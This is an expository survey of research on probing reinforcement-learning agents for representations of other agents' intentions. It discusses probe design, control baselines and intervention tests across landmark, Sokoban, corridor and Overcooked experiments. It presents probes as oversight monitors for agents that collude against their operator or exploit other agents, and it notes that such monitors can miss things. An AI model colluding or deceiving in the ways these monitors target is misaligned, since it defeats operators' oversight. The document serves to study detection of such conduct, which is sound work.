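# How AI agents internally represent the intentions of other agents, and what probes can read

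## Intentions, probes and the checks a probe needs

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue an objective. When several agents share an environment, as cars do at a junction, the right action for each depends on what the others are about to do, which it cannot observe directly. People handle this by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to one another, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. A neural network that learns to act among other agents may develop something that serves a similar purpose, with internal values that vary with a partner's plan or an opponent's weakness.

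Researchers look for such numbers with probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as where another agent is heading, from a network's activations, which are the numbers the network's layers compute between input and output (in a network with memory, these include its hidden state). The modelling agent is the one whose network the probe reads, and the modelled agent is the one whose plan, goal, belief or trait the label describes. If such probes work, they could show an overseer things that don't become visible in behaviour until late, such as that one agent has registered how easily it could fool another, or that two agents have settled on a plan their operator never approved. Whether they work depends on what the label stands for and what else the probe could have picked up.

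### Beliefs, goals and intentions

A belief is what an agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. A goal, or desire, is a state of affairs it prefers. An intention is a plan it is committed to carrying out. According to *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), the dominant view in philosophy before the 1980s used only beliefs and desires, and much of AI research followed. On that view, an intention to do something might be no more than a belief that one will do it. Michael Bratman, the philosopher who did most to change this, thought this reduction was a mistake. "We are planning creatures," he wrote in *Two Faces of Intention*, and people often settle on plans well before they act.

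A person can want to spend Saturday at the sea and also want to spend it in the mountains, but cannot rationally intend both while knowing that one rules out the other. Intentions also tend to persist. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes an agent with an intention as filtering its options through a commitment it has already made, instead of reconsidering every possible action at every moment. Because a plan that persists over many steps may be present in the activations before it shows in behaviour, a probe may be able to detect it early.

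Philosophers disagree about whether intending is a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes Michael Thompson's view that it is not, because states are static and an intention is an action already under way, even if only barely. If Thompson is right, a network may contain nothing separate that counts as an intention. Experimenters work around this disagreement by measuring a substitute for the intention, and four substitutes are common.

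| Label | What the experimenter records | Where it can part from the intention |
|---|---|---|
| Final position | Where the modelled agent stands when the episode ends | Something may block the agent, or it may change course |
| Next move | The action it takes at the following step | One move can serve several plans |
| Strategy class | Which of a fixed list of policies it follows | Two policies can look alike for long stretches |
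| Hidden role | The goal, colour or team that the experimenter gave it | A role settles what earns reward, and leaves the plan open |

Researchers who build agents to model their opponents face the same choice of label. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) argue that no fixed choice suits every task. Only the opponent's next move matters in rock-paper-scissors, while strong chess play also depends on where the position is heading several moves later. Their agent has separate encoders for the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and the agent's own future rewards, and a learned gate weights the four. Across four kinds of game, including simplified poker and a football scenario, this mixture gave more consistent results than any single encoder.

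An opponent's strategy class can also be hard to identify. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a classifier to identify which of ten fixed policies the other agent was following. It did well in a communication game, where the policies used clearly different messages, but could not tell the policies apart in a foraging game or a chase game. Both findings concern agents built to play well, so they apply to probes only by analogy. Still, when a probe fails to find an opponent's next move, the network may still contain information about the opponent's longer plan.

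### Whose intention a probe has found

Suppose two delivery robots approach two doors, and each has learned to take the door the other leaves free. A probe on the first robot's activations predicts the second robot's door correctly 95 times in 100. The probe may have found a representation of where the second robot is going. But because the robots take different doors, a probe that reads only the first robot's own plan and predicts the other door will score just as well. Or the second robot may already be veering left in the camera image, and the probe may be detecting only that movement.

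An overseer would want to know which of these a probe is reading. Catching a colluder, an agent that secretly works toward an outcome its operator has not approved, requires reading the agent's own intention, while catching exploitation requires reading what the agent represents about its victim. Anyone can find a cue in the input by inspecting the input, and an alarm based on that cue will go off whenever it appears, regardless of how the agent interprets it.

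A probe's accuracy, however high, can't show whether it reads the second robot's intention or something correlated with it, such as the first robot's own plan or the second robot's current direction. Testing this requires episodes in which these differ. An experimenter can hold the first robot's plan fixed and vary the second's, or script the second robot to veer left and then go right.

### Modules for modelling others

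Some researchers build in a component specifically to model other agents. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) reviews several neural designs with a dedicated sub-network for the intentions of others. An early and influential design is the ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). They trained it to observe agents that move around small grid mazes and consume objects. Its character net condenses an agent's past episodes into one vector, and its mental state net condenses the current episode so far into another. A prediction net uses both vectors and the current state of the maze to predict the agent's next action, the object it will end up consuming and the squares it will visit.

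The ToMnet could predict the behavior of neural-network agents it had not encountered before, including their mistakes. In some mazes, the objects swapped places when an agent reached a certain square, and the agent could see only a five-by-five window of squares. The ToMnet had access to the whole maze, yet it predicted that an agent would largely carry on as before if the swap was out of view, acting on a false belief. It somewhat overestimated how much faraway swaps affected agents. The pattern held even when its training included no swaps. But the ToMnet is an easier case than an agent that must act, because it only observes and has no plan of its own that someone probing it could mistake for another agent's.

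In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) trained agents that model another player while acting themselves. In their method, Self Other-Modeling, the agent estimates the other player's goal as the one that would have led it to act the same way. The agent's policy network takes in the state, the agent's own goal and its estimate of the other's goal. The agent runs the same network from the other player's position, compares the predicted action with the one the player took, and adjusts the estimate so that the prediction fits better. It did this ten times per step in most experiments. Across three games, the agent reached a correct and lasting estimate of the other's goal in roughly 60 to 80% of episodes.

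A third design, LIAM, drops the assumption that the modelling agent can see what the modelled agent sees and does. Papoudakis and colleagues train an encoder that turns the modelling agent's own history of observations and actions into a vector z, and a decoder that reconstructs the other agent's current observation and action from z. The training loss at each step is the squared error of the reconstructed observation minus the log of the probability the decoder gives to the true action. After training, they discard the decoder, and the policy acts on z and the modelling agent's own observation. In the communication game, the other agent's action could be identified from z more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

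LIAM's z carries information about the other agent because the loss trained it to. The comparison agent in the same experiments is a plain recurrent network trained on reward alone, which is the more common kind of agent. It may or may not model others implicitly in its hidden state. It earned less than LIAM in all three games, but we can't tell from its lower reward what its hidden state contained, so we need a probe to find out.

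Task success does not show that an agent represents other agents' intentions, either. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) warn that where a person would reason about minds, an artificial agent may rely on a simpler rule or an accidental correlation. They therefore require one layer of the network to state the agent's beliefs about the world, and give the agent extra reward for predicting what the others believe. In a small deception game, this raised the average reward of the cooperating agents from 1.89 to 2.76, a result they call preliminary. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue instead for interpreting networks after training, without redesigning them, because designs with built-in transparency scale poorly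 and often perform worse. They also described interpretability work on multi-agent systems at the time as "anecdotal".

### The linear probe and its scores

The standard probe is linear. Write h for the vector of activations at one layer and one moment. For a label with K possible values the probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a table of weights with one row per value, b is a list of K constants, and softmax turns the K scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. Each row of W is a direction in the space of activations, and the further h lies along that direction, the more probable the probe makes that value.

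To train the probe, the experimenter freezes the agent, runs it for many episodes, and stores the activations with their labels. An optimiser then finds the W and b that give the true labels the highest probability. The experimenter tests the probe on episodes not used in training. If only single steps were held out, the probe could score well by recognising the episode, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a large enough classifier could compute the label from almost any complete record of the game, and its success would reveal little about the network under study.

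When the label is yes or no (colluding or not, lying or not), the probe gives each case a single score, and two measures of its performance are common. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Recall at 1% false alarms is the share of positive cases the probe catches when the threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of negative cases.

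AUROC and recall at a fixed false alarm rate can differ widely. A detector that scores every colluder above 98% of innocent agents and below the remaining 2% has an AUROC of 0.98. Its recall at a 1% false alarm rate is zero, because any threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of innocent agents misses every colluder. When colluders are rare, most alarms can be false even if recall is high. Among 10,000 agents with 100 colluders, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate raises 80 true alarms and 99 false ones.

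### What a good score has to survive

A probe should first be compared with an input baseline, which is the same probe trained on the raw input instead of the activations. A network computes its activations from its input, so it can only rearrange the information it receives about the other agent into a form that a weighted sum can extract. The gap in performance between the two probes measures that rearrangement. In *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), for example, a linear probe could read partners' destinations from an agent's hidden layer but hardly at all from its observations. If the network has memory, the baseline needs earlier observations too. The hidden state carries traces of them, so a probe on it may beat a probe on the current observation merely because the other agent's direction of travel takes two frames to see.

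Rearrangement alone doesn't show that the agent learned anything, because an untrained network also rearranges its input. Its random weights mix the input values in many ways, and some of the mixtures happen to suit the probe. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, that even random features hold a good deal of information that a classifier can decode. Only the margin by which a probe does better on the trained network than on an untrained copy is evidence of something the agent learned.

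A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on random labels, which have no real connection to the activations, and reporting the difference:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), if selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe used relevant structure or something spurious. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe on one layer of the language model ELMo tagged parts of speech about as accurately as a probe on a random baseline, but with much higher selectivity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clean result from a test that shuffled whole sequences of labels between examples, which preserves the order within each sequence and breaks only its link to the activations. On a task with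 two equally likely answers, probes given the shuffled labels scored between 0.498 and 0.502, and those given the real labels scored at least 0.9997.

The random-label check wrongly assumes that only the probe's capacity can explain success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the trained language model with a random one, and accuracy on the random labels fell substantially, so the trained model's representation had also contributed. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to investigate further, and it is still worth probing an untrained network as well.

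Uneven labels can also inflate a probe's accuracy. If a partner heads for the same door in 90% of episodes, a probe that ignores the activations and always names that door is right 90% of the time. Experimenters can balance the classes before training, or use a measure that does not reward this constant guess, such as macro F1. For each class, macro F1 takes the harmonic mean of the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are right and the share of true cases the probe finds. It then averages these scores, weighting every class equally. With five classes, one of which covers 90% of cases, the constant guess has an accuracy of 0.90 and a macro F1 of about 0.19.

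Testing a probe on unseen partners is the check most specific to this subject. An agent that always trains with the same few partners may learn to tell them apart by some quirk of movement. A probe can then predict that a partner will go left from the agent's recognition of that partner, even if the agent doesn't represent the partner's plan. The test therefore needs partners that appeared in neither the agent's training nor the probe's. Rabinowitz and colleagues used such partners when they evaluated the ToMnet on 120 agents from fresh training runs. Experiments with language models need a related control, the decliner, which is an agent that receives the same instruction to collude as a colluder but refuses it.

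All of these checks guard against reading too much into a probe's success, but a failure is harder to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that a negative result means only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. The information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot read, so an overseer should not conclude that nothing is wrong because a probe detects nothing.

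### Whether the agent uses what the probe finds

A probe can pass every check and still have found something the agent ignores. Networks compute a great deal that has no effect on their output. Raileanu and colleagues ran into a striking case with the agents they used for comparison. In one of their games two players collect coins of three colours. Each player has a secret colour, and their shared reward is

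R = (coins of the first player's colour)² + (coins of the second player's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

so each player gains by working out the other's colour. Two of the comparison agents had to predict the other player's next action as part of their training, and got it right about half the time with five actions to choose from. They nevertheless picked up the harmful third colour as often as their partner's. The agents had information about the partner's behaviour and did not turn it into better choices.

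To test whether the agent uses the information a probe reads, the experimenter has to change the activations and watch the behaviour. The usual method is to add the probe's direction for a chosen label to the activations. If the agent uses the information, its behaviour should change to fit that label. Any other change is weak evidence, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a network. Adding random directions of the same size is therefore the natural control.

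Deleting a direction is a weaker test than it seems, as *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". A network may hold the same information along several directions, so if the agent's play doesn't change after one is deleted, it may be using the others.

The fullest version of this argument comes from a study of a single agent's own plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a walled eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network was model-free, meaning it had no built-in simulator for trying out moves, and the study tested whether it had learned to plan anyway.

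Bush and colleagues labeled each square of the board in two ways. The first label records whether the agent will later step onto the square and, if so, from which direction. The second records whether the agent will later push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each label has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The network's memory keeps the layout of the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, so a probe for one square in one layer needs only 160 weights. The team trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more from a separate set of levels. They scored the probes with macro F1 because most squares are labeled "never". In every layer, the probes scored much higher than the input baseline. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the decoded plans grew more accurate with each round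 of computation, as one would expect if the network was still computing them.

The team then intervened on the agent in levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent takes the short route if left alone. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The team used 200 levels where the choice concerned the agent's own path and 200 where it concerned a box's path, mirroring and rotating 25 designs for each type.

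| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's path: probe directions | Box's path: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, in about three out of ten levels for the agent's path, and their results varied widely between directions. The 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is therefore less impressive than it looks on its own. The third-layer figures are very strong evidence that the network acts on the plan the probe decodes.

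Sokoban has one player, and the plan was the agent's own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extends this work to language models that navigate a simulated environment, and it too probes for the agent's own plans. With a second player, the same edit should have a different effect if the signal represents the partner's plan. For example, a probe might find a signal in one player's network that its partner will push a certain box left. If the experimenter strengthens that signal, an agent that uses it should respond to the partner's supposed plan, perhaps by leaving the box alone or clearing the squares to its left. If the agent pushes the box left itself, the probe had found the agent's own intention.

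## Three agents dividing up landmarks

One of the earliest tests of whether agents represent each other's plans resembles the example of the two delivery robots. Tambet Matiisen and four colleagues at the University of Tartu presented *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* at a workshop in 2018 and published a longer journal version at the end of 2022. They told the journal's reviewers that, to their knowledge, their work was the first empirical evidence that neural networks represent other agents' intentions.

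The task comes from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* by Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017). Three agents move around a flat area with three landmarks, and they do best if each covers a different landmark without bumping into the others. Nobody tells them who should go where. At every step the reward is

r = −Σᵢ minⱼ(dᵢⱼ) − c

where dᵢⱼ measures how far agent j is from landmark i, and c counts the collisions. If two agents crowd onto one landmark, another stays uncovered, and the team pays for its distance from the nearest agent at every step. (The formula as Matiisen and colleagues printed it has no minus sign before the sum, but the code of the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, the maintained version of the task, subtracts the distances.)

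Each agent observes 14 numbers: its own velocity (two) and position (two), the relative positions of the three landmarks (six), and the relative positions of the other two agents (four). It does not observe the other agents' velocities, and its network has no memory, so it can't work them out from earlier positions. A probe on this network therefore can't be picking up a partner's direction of travel, which was one of the rival explanations in the robot example.

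The network passes the observation o through two hidden layers of 128 units each:

h₁ = max(0, W₁o + b₁)
h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂)

Each agent's network outputs five numbers: a push in each of four directions and a dummy value for doing nothing. During training, a separate network called a critic evaluates each agent's actions using the observations and actions of all three. After training, each agent acts only on its own observation. Matiisen and colleagues trained the agents for 100,000 episodes, froze their weights, and recorded 4,000 more episodes of 25 steps each.

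For each of the 25 steps in an episode, the team trained a separate linear probe on the modelling agent's activations at that step to predict which landmark a partner would cover at the final step. Each probe gets only one example per episode, so neighbouring steps can't inflate its score. The team also trained probes on the observation, the second hidden layer and the actions to see where along the network the information became easier or harder to read.

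### How a constant guess can look like mind-reading

Each agent tended to take a particular landmark. In one training run, the agents covered all three landmarks, one each, in 48% of episodes. Within those episodes, agent 1 took landmark 1 in 74% of cases, agent 2 took landmark 2 in 75%, and agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99%. Landmarks appear at random places in every episode, so "landmark 3" is only a position in a list. Agent 3 had learned to go to whichever landmark came third in its observation.

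This is a sensible arrangement for a team that always trains together, but it ruins the experiment because a probe can score well without reading the agents' internal states. A probe that always predicts landmark 3 for agent 3 is right in 99% of cases, and constant guesses for the other two agents are right in 74% and 75%. The average is about 83%, which is higher than the probes scored after the researchers removed the problem.

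Matiisen and colleagues removed most of the agents' preferences for particular landmarks by shuffling the order of the agents at the start of every training episode. The order determines where each partner's coordinates appear in an agent's observation, so an agent could no longer assume that the partner listed in a given position would always take the same landmark. The labels became much more balanced as a result. Some preference remained, which the team thinks explains why even the probes on the observation and the actions did slightly better than chance.

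### What the probes could read

With three landmarks, random guessing is right 33% of the time. In the 2018 version, probes on the first hidden layer predicted a partner's final landmark with 50 to 70% accuracy, rising as the episode went on. In the journal version, accuracy was 55 to 80%, measured with four-fold cross-validation (each quarter of the episodes serves once as the test set) instead of a single random test set. Probes on the observation and on the actions were close to chance, and probes on the second layer did worse than those on the first. An agent's own final landmark was generally easier to read from its activations than a partner's.

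The low score from the observation has a simple explanation. Suppose a partner is at position a and landmark k is at position l. The squared distance between them is

|a − l|² = |a|² − 2a·l + |l|²

Finding the landmark nearest the partner requires comparing this quantity across the three landmarks. Its last two terms multiply observed numbers by each other or by themselves, which a weighted sum of those numbers cannot do. A hidden layer can approximate these products, and the first layer's higher score suggests that it does something similar.

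It is less clear how much of this the agents learned. A layer of 128 units with random weights would also approximate distances to some extent, and Matiisen and colleagues did not report probing an untrained network.

A more serious rival explanation is that the probe reads the modelling agent's own plan. If all three agents end up on different landmarks, then knowing where the modelling agent is going rules out one landmark for each partner, and a guess between the remaining two is right half the time. A probe that read only that plan could therefore reach 50%, the bottom of the range reported in 2018. The plan alone can't explain the higher scores later in the episode, which would require further information, such as the partners' positions. The drop in the second layer is also some evidence against this explanation, because one would expect the agent's own plan to be at least as easy to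 read closer to the output. The team's significance tests don't rule it out, because they compared the scores with 33% rather than 50%.

The accuracy never reached 100%, even at the last steps, when partners should be at or near their landmarks. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that an agent only needs to know whether the landmark it wants will be free, not which partner is going where. If so, a better label for the probe would have been whether any other agent was going to take the modelling agent's landmark. The task may require even less. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, agents that see only their nearest neighbours can generally still solve it by greedily covering nearby landmarks.

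### Above chance before anyone has moved

The probes beat chance at the first time step. In the maintained code, every agent starts at a random position with zero velocity, so a partner's movement cannot yet reveal where it is going. Matiisen and colleagues suggest the prediction may rely on an assumption that each agent goes to its closest landmark.

That forecast would be useful, but the network could make it from the layout alone. It would make the same forecast for a partner committed to the nearest landmark, a partner with no plan yet, and a partner about to go somewhere else. If an intention is a commitment, as Bratman held, the observation at the first step doesn't show whether a partner has one. Much the same is true at step 20, because the network still sees only positions. The probes may improve over the episode simply because the partners get closer to where they end up.

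A fairer test would use only episodes in which a partner does not finish at the landmark it started nearest to. This can happen when two agents start closest to the same landmark and one has to go to another. If a probe could predict the final landmark in those episodes, the network would have to be computing how the three agents will divide the landmarks, which is much closer to modelling a plan. The team did not report results separately for these episodes.

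One of the journal's reviewers called the conclusion "a very big claim" and doubted that a landmark counted as an intention. The team replied that they meant a plan to cover a specific landmark. That is a reasonable definition, but their label records where an agent ended up, which the layout in this task predicts fairly well whether or not the agent has a plan.

### Partners that always go to the same place

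Because the agents had favourite landmarks, they also worked poorly with new partners. Matiisen and colleagues paired a trained agent with two scripted "Sheldon" agents, named after a sitcom character who insists on his usual spot on the couch. Each scripted agent went straight to a fixed landmark and stayed there, so the trained agent only had to go to the remaining one. The table shows how often the three agents covered all the landmarks, using trained agents from the same training run as before. When the trained agent was with its two usual partners, they covered all the landmarks 48% of the time.

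| Landmark left free | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark 1 | 65% | 28% | 5% |
| Landmark 2 | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| Landmark 3 | 3% | 2% | 78% |

When its favourite landmark was free, each agent did better with scripted partners than with its usual ones, because the scripted partners always covered the other landmarks. When agent 3 had to go anywhere else, it almost always failed. Its partners were not hard to predict, since they soon sat on their landmarks and their positions were in its observation, but the agents made little use of this information. Across five training runs, the collision rate rose from 0.50 with the usual partners to 6.29 with scripted ones, as one would expect if agents kept pushing toward occupied landmarks.

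The team tried three changes to the training, and measured how often the agents covered every landmark.

| Training | With usual partners | With scripted partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| One network shared by all agents | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Several networks for each agent | 60.8% | 29.5% |

Shuffling nearly closed the gap, but the agents did worse with their usual partners. Lowe and colleagues had proposed training several networks for each agent and picking one at random in each episode, so that no agent could overfit to a single rival. In this task, that method produced the best results among usual partners but the worst when agents joined a new team, because they still developed favourites. The 50 to 70% probe results come from the shuffled agents, which had been pushed to pay more attention to their partners.

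Researchers call this overfitting to one's training partners co-adaptation. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured it by training several pairs of agents that differed only in their random starting weights and then swapping partners between pairs. If D is the average reward of pairs that trained together and O the average for swapped pairs, the proportion lost is

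R₋ = (D − O) / D

On a small laser-tag map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a larger map, where the agents saw a smaller share of the whole, the loss was 71.7%. In an apple-gathering game that requires no coordination, the loss was 0.3%. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) write in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that agents that train together still struggle to infer what a new partner intends.

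Co-adapted agents can seem to predict each other without observing anything. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* by Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), four agents played a game that rewarded them only for correctly predicting one another's actions. Agents that saw their neighbours' previous actions scored between 9.6 and 10. Agents that received no observations still scored about 9, because all four had settled into a predictable routine. When the experimenters replaced two of the four with agents following fixed policies, every version scored below 5. They then trained new agents from scratch alongside two partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Networks with memory learned to follow the cycles, while agents without observations failed. An agent may be able to model its partners and still not do so if a habit earns the same reward.

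### A partner's hidden corridor

Matiisen and colleagues never changed the activations to test whether the agents' behaviour would change too. The researcher Calvin Cao tried this in a different task, described in his blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026). Two agents start at the bottom of a grid nine squares wide and seven high, and each has to reach a goal at the top through a left, centre or right corridor. Each agent receives its own goal at the start and never sees the other's. If both enter a narrow passage at the same time, they collide and lose reward. The network is a modified version of the one in the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues, and its memory preserves the layout of the grid.

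Cao trained linear probes on one agent's memory to predict which corridor its partner would choose. Their macro F1 was 0.344 at step zero, about chance, and 0.903 by step five. Because the goal was hidden, this result is cleaner than the landmark task's. The starting layout evidently did not reveal the goal, so the information had to come from watching the partner move. But by step five the partner may already be in its corridor, and a memory that preserves the grid's layout could contain the partner's current square. Cao reports no input baseline, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.903 reflects more than the partner's position.

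Cao intervened by scaling the probe's direction for a corridor to the size of the memory state and adding it to the agent's network during an episode. This slightly shifted the agent's immediate action probabilities but did not change its route. Only the direction for the right corridor affected those probabilities more than a random direction did, by a factor of 1.35. By comparison, Bush and colleagues had redirected their Sokoban player in almost every level by editing the third layer.

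Cao's geometric explanation is that the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor may not be one that the rest of the network responds to, and that the network may spread the information thinly over many of its 2,016 memory values. That is plausible, but the agent may instead not use the information. It may also have had little reason to change its route, since it still had its own goal to reach, and a belief about the partner should at most have made it wait or go around. And if the edit lasts only one step, the next observation could correct it by showing where the partner really is. A better test would check whether the agent waits at passages where the two agents' paths conflict.

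Editing a representation of another agent can work in simpler conditions. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the output of two simple automata that respond to each other. When the network's belief about one automaton was replaced with a belief taken from a different sequence, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. However, this network only makes predictions and has no goal of its own that could limit the effect of an edit.

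Cao also points out a confound: both agents ran on the same network weights, so what the probe decodes might be a by-product of the sharing. An agent still has to infer its partner's private goal from the partner's movements, but shared weights make it harder to tell whose plan a signal represents. A network that has learned to steer its own agent to the right corridor may reuse the same features when it sees a partner heading there, and a probe trained on the partner's corridor could pick them up. Adding the probe's direction might then push the agent itself toward the right corridor. Sharing also means that each agent has only encountered a partner that behaves exactly as it would, so the result may not carry over to other partners. Cao plans to train the agents separately next.

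## Cooks in Overcooked and their partners' abilities

Agents that always train with the same partners can rely on habit, as the landmark agents did. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) built a task in which habit fails. Their agent meets a different partner in each episode and earns more if it works out what that partner is good at. It has no module for modelling others. It learns from a reward for delivering soup and a bonus for filling the pot and starting to cook. The bonus fades out over the first third of training.

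### An agent that assigns the work

In Overcooked-AI, two cooks share a kitchen, here no larger than five squares by five, and earn a reward for each soup they deliver. They must prepare ingredients (subtask 1) and serve the soup (subtask 2) by fetching a bowl, filling it and delivering it. The partner uses two fixed networks, one for each subtask, which the researchers trained beforehand. Partners differ only in how many time steps they must wait between actions on each subtask, written v₁ and v₂. A partner with v = [2, 8] is quick at preparing ingredients and slow at serving. The waiting times came from {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9} in training and {0, 2, 3, 8, 10} in testing.

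The modelling agent has an extra action that sets which subtask the partner works on, so it is useful to know the partner's speed. If the partner is slow at serving, the agent can assign it to ingredients and serve the soup itself. Because the modelling agent chooses the partner's goal, it has to infer the partner's ability rather than a hidden goal. The experimenters set that ability, so their label for it is exact, unlike a label that uses an agent's final position as a proxy for its intention.

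A fast cook and a slow one look the same in a single snapshot of the kitchen, so the agent has to accumulate evidence. Its network is a gated recurrent unit, which combines each observation o with a hidden state h of 128 numbers carried over from the step before:

hₜ = GRU(oₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three others that each lack one ingredient.

| Agent | Memory | Partners in training | Assigns subtasks | How well a probe read the partner's speed |
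|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Varied | Yes | Best |
| Single-partner | Yes | One | Yes | Second |
| Non-influential | Yes | Varied | No | Worst |
| Feedforward | No | Varied | Yes | No hidden state to probe |

With unfamiliar partners, the full agent delivered more soup than the single-partner and feedforward agents. Its partners also spent more of their time on whichever subtask they were faster at.

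### Reading speed from an averaged memory

For the probes, the team ran each recurrent agent with 46 partners in five kitchens, 20 episodes per combination. They averaged the hidden state from the start of the episode up to step t,

xₜ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₜ) / t

and trained linear probes to classify the partner's speed from xₜ, with one probe for each subtask and each value of t. Sixteen of the 20 episodes went into training and four into testing. The score takes account of how far off a wrong answer is.

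Averaging works well for speed, which stays the same throughout the episode, but it would blend an intention that lasts ten steps with whatever came before. These probes therefore don't show whether a partner's plans can be read in the same kitchens. Calvin Cao tried to extend the corridor experiment to Overcooked, but the probing failed, which *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* attributes to a mismatch in architecture.

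The baseline was a probe trained on random numbers instead of hidden states, with the true speeds as labels. At the start of an episode, the probes trained on hidden states did no better than this baseline, so the starting layout evidently doesn't reveal the speeds. This is reassuring because the landmark probes beat chance before anyone had moved. Over the episode, accuracy rose for all three recurrent agents as they watched their partners work, most for the full agent and least for the non-influential one.

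Random numbers are an easy baseline to beat because they contain no information about the partner. An average of the raw observations might also reveal a partner's speed, since a slow cook stays longer on each square. Mon-Williams and colleagues don't report results for that input baseline or for an untrained network. Comparing the three agents partly makes up for this. They have the same architecture, so a difference in their scores more likely comes from how they trained. Still, the team trained five copies of an agent for each kitchen and kept the one with the highest return, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the gap.

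The probe's test episodes also involved partners from its own training data. These partners run the same two networks and differ only in speed, so the probe can only tell them apart by their speeds. The overlap would be a serious flaw if the partners had incidental quirks that the probe could use to identify them.

The order of the bottom two agents is harder to explain. The single-partner agent never had a reason to tell partners apart, yet new partners could be distinguished better from its memory than from that of the non-influential agent, which had trained with many. Influence over the partner seems to have mattered more than training with a variety of partners. This may be partly due to what each agent could observe. The non-influential agent could not choose its partner's subtask, so the researchers switched the subtask for it, apparently halfway through each episode. Until then, the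 agent could not learn how fast its partner was at the other subtask.

### The agent's own orders as a rival explanation

The probe might be reading the modelling agent's decision instead of the partner's ability. The full agent tends to assign a partner the subtask it is faster at, and its hidden state presumably reflects that assignment. A probe that detected only that the agent had assigned a partner to ingredients would therefore predict the partner's speed at ingredients better than chance. It would also do worst on the non-influential agent, because that agent gives no orders, and the team's probe did do worst there.

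The agent must have picked up something about its partners' speeds, because otherwise its orders couldn't suit them. But an overseer would want to know whether a probe is reading the agent's estimate of a partner or its decision about that partner. Testing partners with waiting times of [0, 2] and [8, 10] would help to separate the estimate from the decision. Both are faster at subtask 1, so the best order may well be the same, but the first is quick at everything and the second is slow at everything. If a probe can distinguish them when the agent gives both the same orders, it is reading more than the order. The experimenters could also assign the subtasks at random while a trained agent watches.

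Mon-Williams and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden state, so the evidence that the agent uses what it has learned about its partner is behavioural. The agent assigns subtasks sensibly, but nobody has shown that the information the probe reads guides those assignments. If it does, adding the probe's direction for "slow at serving" to the hidden state should make the agent stop assigning serving to its partner. The team proposes a related experiment for future work, in which an agent starts an episode with its hidden state from the end of an earlier episode with the same partner. Using the hidden state from an episode with a different partner would be more revealing, since the agent should then assign the wrong subtask until it adapts to its actual partner.

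### A change of partner and a partner out of sight

In a second experiment, the partner changed partway through the episode. During training, this happened at an unpredictable moment in half the episodes. In the test, the agent worked for 300 steps with a partner that was fast at ingredients and slow at serving, then, without a memory reset, for 300 steps with one that was slow at ingredients and fast at serving. In all three kitchens tested, soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent went from assigning mostly ingredients to assigning mostly serving.

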